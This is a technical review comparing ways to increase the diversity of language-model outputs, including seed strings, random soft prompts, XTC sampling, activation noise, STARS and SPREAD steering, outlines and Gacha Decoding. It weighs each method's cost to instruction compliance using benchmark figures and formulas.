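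They tested it on very small tasks with exact rules. In one, the training examples come from a hidden family tree, and the model has to write two siblings followed by their parent. The natural approach is to choose the parent first, but the parent comes last in the text. An output counts only if it obeys the rule, doesn't appear in the training data and doesn't repeat another output.

When given random strings, the models produced many different valid outputs even under greedy decoding, where the string is the only source of randomness. Longer strings worked better. This method, called seed-conditioning, gave the highest scores across the two models tested, GPT-2 (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). Without the strings, Gemma produced almost no valid new outputs at any temperature tried because it kept repeating itself.

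Nagarajan and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. A random string may let the model work out a single idea, whereas ordinary sampling requires it to consider many ideas at once and compute probabilities for all of them at each step. Fixing the randomness in advance may also help the model coordinate choices that depend on one another.

A story has such choices, because the animal, its trouble and the rescue have to fit together. With ordinary sampling, the model has to assign probabilities to the openings of many possible stories and then build on whichever word is sampled. With a seed, it could settle on a kitten, a tall tree and a neighbour's ladder before writing the first word. The hypothesis is that the seeded version is easier to learn and compute, although ordinary sampling can in principle produce any mix of stories, since the probability of a text is the product of its tokens'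 probabilities.

The residual-stream noise that Khalid and colleagues use can't play this role because it changes at every block and token. A random string and PRISM's noise both stay in the cache and are available at every step.

Keeping the noise the same throughout a text might not help a model that hasn't been trained to turn a random vector into a plan. Danilov and colleagues held random directions fixed for whole texts, and most had no consistent effect. An easy test would be to draw one noise vector per block at the start of each story and reuse it at every token. The noise would still add up across blocks, but attention could no longer average it out over many tokens, so the safe amount of noise might be smaller.

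The evidence for seed-conditioning is limited. For GPT-2, it had an advantage on two of the four tasks only with top-k sampling, which restricts the competing randomness from token sampling. Nagarajan and colleagues do not fully understand why the method works, and say that it may not carry over to realistic data. However, their score counts only outputs that obey the rule, so a high score requires both variety and compliance. PRISM's measures do not combine the two.

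### Random vectors without any training

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tests whether a fixed random input can work without training. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors inserted into the input as if they were token embeddings, and developers normally train these vectors for a task. The paper instead uses random vectors, usually 10 to 20, with a new set for each attempt. Their values match the average and spread of the model's embedding values. This adds positions to the prompt and leaves the embeddings of the actual words unchanged.

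The random vectors made solutions to maths problems more varied. Over 300 attempts at each of 64 problems, the average embedding distance between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's solutions rose from 0.061 to 0.088. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose only from 91.8% to 92.8% on a set of 500 problems. On a much harder set of 30, it rose from 20.0% to 36.7%, or five more problems solved.

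Unlike noise with a clean prompt, random soft prompts also change the probabilities of the first token. They changed the ranking of the candidate tokens too, which temperature never does. Accuracy on a single attempt was 73.3% with the soft prompts and 73.9% without them. At a temperature of 2, accuracy was 20.8%, even though the first token's probabilities shifted less. But the high temperature applied to every token, so FIRE, which raises the temperature for only the first token, would have been a fairer comparison.

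The paper also tested temperatures that fell gradually to 1 during the answer, and all did worse than a constant temperature of 1. But these schedules started at 2 or higher and, on the larger problem set, took about 550 tokens to fall to 1, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a short burst of randomness.

The influence of the random vectors fades without a decay schedule. If the prompt contains *L* random vectors and the model can attend to *n* real tokens, the share of a head's attention that goes to the random vectors is

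$$w = \frac{L}{L + n\,e^{g}}$$

where *g* measures how much better the current query matches the real tokens than the random ones. As the answer grows, *n* rises and the share falls. With 20 random vectors, a 100-token question and *g* = 0, it drops from 17% at the start to about 3% after 570 tokens. In the paper's measurements *g* mostly rose during the answer too, which speeds up the decline.

The random vectors' influence has much less time to fade in a short story. With a 200-token prompt and a 120-token story, the same formula gives 9% at the start and 6% at the end. Unless *g* rises quickly, the vectors would influence the ending nearly as much as the opening.

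Random vectors can also seriously reduce accuracy, depending on their position. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, for one set of random vectors at each position.

| Model and prompt format | No random vectors | Before the prompt | At the end of the question or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chat format | 85.8% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, chat format | 95.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
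| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain text | 84.2% | 84.3% | 54.1% |

The Llama result makes sense because every token can attend to the vectors before it. Random vectors at the start can therefore alter the stored keys and values of the whole question, while vectors after the question leave them unchanged. Accuracy can still fall when they are unchanged. It fell by 30 points in the plain-text result, where the random vectors come right before the answer with no turn markers in between.

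A single random token can also keep a model from repeating the same opening. *Moir* (2026) had OLMo-2-7B-Instruct generate text without any prompt, and more than 52% of its outputs began with the marker for an assistant's turn. With one random token in front, no first token appeared in more than 0.66% of outputs. However, that model had no request to follow. Models given random soft prompts did, but the tests were maths, code and multiple-choice questions with a correct result. A model can solve such a problem in many ways, whereas a story with seven requirements can fail on any one of them.

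## Other ways to get variety, and what they cost in compliance

Activation noise is one of several ways to vary a model's output. Other methods change how the software picks tokens, make several answers differ from one another as the model writes them, or choose between ideas at random before the model starts writing. Only one of the methods below has IFEval scores. For the rest, the effect on compliance has to be inferred from quality ratings, syntax checks and a few printed examples.

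### Dropping the most likely token

XTC (Exclude Top Choices) works on the final probabilities, as top-k and top-p do, but removes tokens from the top of the ranking instead of the bottom. At each step, the software finds every token whose probability is at least some threshold, usually 10%. If two or more tokens qualify, it removes all of them except the least likely, either every time or with a fixed chance, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

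In the earlier example, "key" has a probability of 66.5%, "kitten" 24.5% and "comet" 9.0%. XTC deletes "key", which raises "kitten" to 73% and "comet" to 27%. If it does this half the time, "comet" comes up 18% of the time, about as often as at a temperature of 1.8.

XTC and temperature differ most when the model is nearly certain of the next token. If one token has a probability above 90%, the others share less than 10%, so no second token can reach the threshold and XTC does nothing. Temperature changes the probabilities at every step, including these. For a token with a 1% chance of error, a temperature of 1.15 raises that chance to 1.8%. Over 100 such tokens, the chance of at least one error rises from 63% to 84%.

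*XTC* reports how its method affects instruction following in Llama 3.3 70B. The light setting applies the method at 25% of eligible steps, and the medium setting at 50%. The temperature of 1.15 was chosen to raise distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences in a text that are unique, about as much as the medium setting does.

| Setting | IFEval, strict, per prompt | Change in points | Gain in Distinct-2 |
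|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 81.2% | – | – |
| XTC, light | 80.8% | −0.4 | 8.0% |
| XTC, medium | 79.5% | −1.7 | 13.5% |
| Temperature 1.15 | 72.4% | −8.8 | 14.0% |

The paper gives no error bars for these scores. For one pass over IFEval's 541 prompts, the 8.8-point loss is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real. The 1.7-point loss at the medium setting is less than one standard error, so the true effect there could be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 3.

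Distinct-2 is also an odd measure to match on, because it measures repetition within a text, not differences between answers. On another model, Gemma 3 27B, the medium setting made answers differ more in wording but hardly more in meaning. The average embedding distance was 0.291 without XTC and 0.293 with it. A stronger setting reached 0.352, about the same as a temperature of 1.3, but the paper has no IFEval score for a setting that strong. So XTC may keep the loss of compliance small only at settings where it adds little variety of meaning.

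In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of texts from Gemma, with XTC at full strength, raters found the XTC version more creative in 62% of judgements and the ordinary version in 21%.

XTC harms tasks with exact answers at lower settings than the IFEval results suggest. The paper puts the safe limit at 15% of eligible steps for code and 20% for extracting structured data, both below the light setting. XTC can also delete the token that ends a text. In a 60-word story, the model may give the end marker a 70% probability and another sentence 20%, and XTC would then force it to continue. To avoid this, the software can skip XTC at any step where it would delete the end marker or a line break.

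Activation noise has no rule that spares near-certain tokens, and unlike XTC it changes both the computation behind the scores and the entries in the cache. A simple test would be to run a model on stories that already meet every requirement, with and without noise, and measure how far the probability falls for tokens that had more than 90% without it. This would show, without a judge or new stories, whether noise at a given dose mostly affects tokens for which the model had several plausible options.

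Higher temperature remains the usual comparison, although researchers found as early as 2024 that it relates only weakly to novelty. Newer results are mixed. Raising the temperature increased embedding distance on Gemma, as above, but Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) found in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* that raising it from 1 to 1.5 made DeepSeek-V3.2's stories more varied in wording and less varied in meaning. The share of unique three-word sequences rose from 0.93 to 0.98, while a judge's diversity rating fell from 5.31 to 4.74 out of 10. Qwen3-4B's diversity rating rose slightly, from 1.89 to 2.22, but the quality of its stories fell from 7.10 to 6.79.

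### Pushing parallel answers apart

Independent random noise can push two answers in similar directions by chance, or in directions that have little effect on later layers. STARS, described in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), instead generates several answers at once and chooses the pushes together. At every token, it collects the activations of all the answers at one layer and adds a different vector to each.

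They choose vectors that make the activations span the largest possible volume. With two answers, this is the area of the parallelogram between two activation vectors. If both have length 1, the area is 0.17 when they are 10 degrees apart and 1 when they are perpendicular. For *N* answers, put the activations in the columns of a matrix *H* and the pushes in the columns of *V*. The method then looks for

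$$\max_V \; \det\left((H+V)^\top (H+V)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\top V = \alpha I$$

The determinant is the squared volume. The condition makes the pushes perpendicular to one another and gives each a length of √α. Solving this exactly at every token would be too slow, so the practical version takes a single step. It starts from random directions perpendicular to all the activations, then adds a component along the activations. This component stretches the existing differences between the answers.

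The pushes can be very large. Zhu and colleagues set α to a constant *C* times the square of *H*'s spectral norm (the most that *H* can stretch a vector). When the *N* activations are nearly identical, each push is √(*CN*) times as long as an activation. With 20 answers and *C* = 0.5, that is 3.2 times as long, compared with 0.175 times for a single addition in the story experiment. But STARS acts at only one layer, and on the outputs of the attention heads, which are usually much smaller than the residual stream.

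In one benchmark, a model writes 20 tests for a short program and is scored on line coverage, the share of the program's lines that at least one test runs. The next table gives line coverage for the stronger setting of each method, with the share of tests with valid syntax in brackets. It also includes a baseline with random steering vectors.

| Model and temperature | Sampling only | Random vectors | STARS |
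|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B, 1.0 | 5% (90%) | 6% (90%) | 35% (80%) |
| Gemma-1.1-2B, 0.2 | 1% (96%) | 2% (96%) | 39% (79%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.0 | 60% (18%) | 72% (22%) | 91% (72%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 0.2 | 5% (8%) | 58% (18%) | 91% (73%) |

STARS had by far the highest coverage in all four rows. But coverage depends on correctness as well as variety, because a test that doesn't run covers nothing. Much of the gain on Qwen probably comes from the fourfold or greater rise in valid tests, and it isn't clear why pushing activations apart would repair syntax. On Gemma, valid syntax fell by 10 to 17 points, which is the kind of drop one would expect. The baseline is also unreliable, because the paper lists Gemma's coverage under ordinary sampling at temperature 1 as 5.36% in one place and 0% in another.

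The random vectors are the closest thing here to activation noise. They barely helped Gemma. On Qwen, random vectors at a temperature of 0.2 gave about the same coverage and validity as ordinary sampling at 1.0, as if randomness inside the network had made up for the reduced randomness in token choice. At a temperature of 1.0, they added 12 points. Zhu and colleagues do not define the length of the random vectors, so the advantage of STARS over them could come from longer vectors as well as better directions.

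In a second benchmark, the model must propose four scientific ideas about a keyword. With Qwen2.5-3B at a temperature of 1, the stronger STARS setting raised the average variety score over three runs from 5.27 to 5.75 out of 10 and lowered average originality from 6.01 to 5.75. At a temperature of 0.2, it raised variety from 2.60 to 5.08. In a separate single run, weak random vectors again raised variety at 0.2, from 2.61 to 3.27, but not at 1.

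Neither benchmark scored instruction following, but one printed example is relevant. The prompt set a limit of 100 words per idea. For the keyword "periodic table", ordinary sampling produced four similar ideas for an educational app, each 37 to 43 words long. STARS produced four much more varied ideas of 45 to 106 words, one of which broke the limit. A single example is weak evidence, and nobody has reported how often this happens, although the word counts of the replies could have been checked.

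Zhu and colleagues also tried steering the output of the feed-forward part, which they label the residual stream. The weaker setting worked well there, with 34% coverage on Gemma at a temperature of 1. The stronger setting reduced valid syntax to 26% and coverage to almost zero, while attention steering at the same setting still worked. This looks like the opposite of the story experiment, where attention-output noise caused more collapses than residual-stream noise. Differences in the absolute size of the push could explain both results, because STARS scales each push to the activations where it acts, so the same setting produces a larger push where activations are larger.

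*Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes SPREAD, an earlier method from much of the same team. SPREAD adds up the squared volumes for every subset of the answers, so that a single outlier can't account for all the spread. It computes steering vectors at tokens 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600, and keeps adding the same vectors at the model's last layer in between.

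They tested it on three sets of maths problems with two Qwen2.5 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. With the maths-tuned model at a temperature of 0.8, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on AIME24, a gain of only three problems out of 30. The share rose from 83.6% to 85.2% on the set of 500 problems and fell from 51.0% to 49.9% on the set of 675.

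The gains in variety were also mostly on AIME24, where the baseline varies erratically with temperature. As the temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.2, ordinary sampling from the untuned model gives 6.67, 3.6, 3.37, 6.17 and then 2.97 distinct solution methods. SPREAD stays between 5 and 7 throughout, and it barely differs from the baseline where the baseline is high.

Very small perturbations would explain the weak results. Under the paper's formula, an activation with 1,536 coordinates and an RMS of 1 gets a perturbation 0.4% or 1.3% of its length, depending on the setting, and the percentage is lower for larger activations. No later block can amplify the perturbation. The main experiments include no random vectors of the same size, so they can't show that the optimised directions matter.

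### Randomising the idea instead of the text

A model can also write normally from a prompt that differs each time. Zhang and colleagues first ask the model for a set of outlines, each a list of four to six keywords for things like tone, perspective and focus. The model then writes one answer per outline. In a second version, the model proposes four aspects that could vary, with eight values for each, which gives 4,096 combinations. A program then picks combinations that differ as much as possible from those already chosen.

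They compared these methods with repeating the prompt unchanged and with an existing method in which the model makes up a random string and uses it as a seed. Each method produced 20 stories for each of 100 prompts. GPT-5.3 rated how different the stories in each pair were and how good each story was, both out of 10. The table gives diversity, with quality in brackets.

| Model | Same prompt | Random string | Keyword combinations | Outlines |
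|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.96 (8.59) | 3.55 (8.17) | 6.16 (8.86) | 8.71 (8.73) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.31 (8.21) | 3.74 (8.01) | 6.93 (8.40) | 8.07 (8.16) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.89 (7.10) | 2.12 (6.56) | 5.74 (8.19) | 6.51 (8.04) |

Outlines greatly increased diversity in all three models, with similar or better quality. Embedding distance rose less in the two larger models, from 0.28 to 0.37 in GPT-5-mini and from 0.34 to 0.38 in DeepSeek, so the judge's assessment may partly reflect differences in tone and form. The method worked even in a model with 4 billion parameters.

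The random strings did worse than the unchanged prompt in two of the models. These models had no training in how to use a random string, unlike those in the seed-conditioning experiments. Zhang and colleagues measure how much of a source's variety reaches the text with a transmission score:

$$T = \frac{I(Y;Z \mid X)}{H(Z \mid X)}$$

Here *X* is the prompt, *Z* the outline or string, and *Y* the answer. The numerator is how much information the answer carries about the source, and the denominator is the source's entropy. On a set of everyday requests, Qwen3-4B scored 0.55 with outlines and 0.003 with random strings.

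The ranking is believable, but 0.55 can't be the actual share of the outline that reaches the answer. The estimate amounts to 1.74 bits of information about the outline per token of text, or more than 400 bits in a 200-word answer, which is far more than a handful of keywords contains at about 3 bits per token. It is probably too high because the calculation compares each answer with only ten other outlines, which makes the answer look much more surprising than it is.

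*Gacha Decoding* makes the random choices one at a time. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, use this procedure:

1. The model lists the decisions that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting and main character, without making them.
2. For the first decision, it lists distinct options, and a random number generator picks one with equal probability.
3. It repeats this for each later decision, with options that fit the choices so far.
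4. It proposes several complete plans, and the generator picks one.
5. It writes the answer from the prompt, the choices and the plan.

A story set in ancient Rome can then get options about gladiators that a general list of plots might not include. Each decision also multiplies the number of possible stories, so five decisions with eight options each allow 32,768 combinations.

Geng and colleagues measure variety with a Vendi score that counts only answers whose quality is above 95% of the average for direct sampling on the same prompt. For fiction, they average the score over eight attributes, including premise, setting and resolution. With 128 answers per prompt, GPT-OSS-120B scored 9.44 with Gacha and 5.25 with ordinary sampling. At a temperature of 3 with top-k truncation to 10 tokens, it scored 3.07 because few of the stories met the quality threshold.

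The external random numbers are essential. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists, its score on fiction fell from 10.08 to 6.75, because it favoured options near the middle of the list. When the random generator still chose, but the model listed complete plans instead of making one decision at a time, it scored 8.20.

Gacha also works with greedy decoding, since its variety comes from the dice and not from the token probabilities. Across five Qwen 3.5 models, its diversity rose with the models' scores on IFBench, another test of how well models follow checkable instructions. The variety of fiction from direct sampling, without the quality filter, barely differed between the smallest model (5.85) and the 27-billion-parameter one (5.79). A small model that adheres poorly to constraints may therefore gain the least from Gacha.

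Simply asking for a list of distinct answers in one reply often beat the more elaborate earlier methods that Geng and colleagues tested, especially for short answers. This approach would suit a set of 60-word stories, since the model generates each story with the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them.

### When an idea conflicts with the prompt

Idea-level methods don't perturb the activations or token probabilities, so they don't themselves make the model more likely to miscount words or misplace a bracket. But a random choice can contradict the instructions. For the Arabic stories, an outline could call for a nostalgic narrator, which may lead the model to use the past tense, or for a friendship between two named children when the prompt allows only one name.

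Zhang and colleagues tell the model to obey every constraint in the original task when it writes. But their request for outlines doesn't mention constraints, and their writing instructions add a target of about 200 words, which would conflict with a 60-word limit. Their quality score combines coherence, relevance and overall quality, so it could stay high even when the output fails individual requirements. Geng and colleagues' filter, when used on fiction, has the same weakness. It keeps weak stories out of the diversity score, but a test maker would still have to find and discard them.

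These conflicts are easier to prevent than errors caused by noise, because the choices are written in plain words before the story is generated. A test maker could randomise only what the prompt leaves open, such as the place, the lost object and the person who helps, and never tense, length or the number of names. Eight options for each of those three would give 512 combinations, enough to give each of fifty stories a different one.

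### What each method requires

The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the table describes the methods without ranking them. PRISM is not in the table because it needs training.

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation | What varies | Evidence on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | A sampling setting | None | Wording, and sometimes meaning | 8.8 IFEval points lost at 1.15 in one model; more broken constraints at 1.8 in three of the Arabic models |
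| XTC | Control over token probabilities | Almost none | Mostly wording at mild settings | 0.4 and 1.7 IFEval points lost in one model, without error bars |
| Residual-stream noise | The model's activations | Almost none | Meaning, and wording in two of five models | Little change in three small models, more broken constraints in two |
| STARS | Activations of answers generated in step | 2% to 66% more time | Ideas and program tests | No direct test; valid syntax fell in one model and rose in another |
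| SPREAD | Activations of answers generated in step | An optimisation at up to four points in each batch | Solution methods, mainly on 30 problems | None |
| Outlines or keywords | Ordinary prompts | One extra request per set of answers | Content, tone and perspective | General quality ratings only |
| Gacha Decoding | Ordinary prompts and a random number generator | Several extra steps per answer | Content, one decision at a time | General quality ratings for fiction |

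Access to the model often determines which method can be used. Like activation noise, STARS and SPREAD need the model's internals, so they can't run through a company's interface. Users may not even be able to change the temperature there. Geng and colleagues could not change it for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on. Outlines and Gacha work with any model that accepts a prompt, including the small local ones in the story experiment.

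For someone running a local model, the most useful missing comparison is between residual-stream noise and a list of random story settings and plot problems. Khalid and colleagues' prompt, models and seven constraint checks would work for both, and a third set of stories could combine the two methods. If the list alone gave as much variety with fewer broken constraints, there would be little reason to add noise to the activations for this task.
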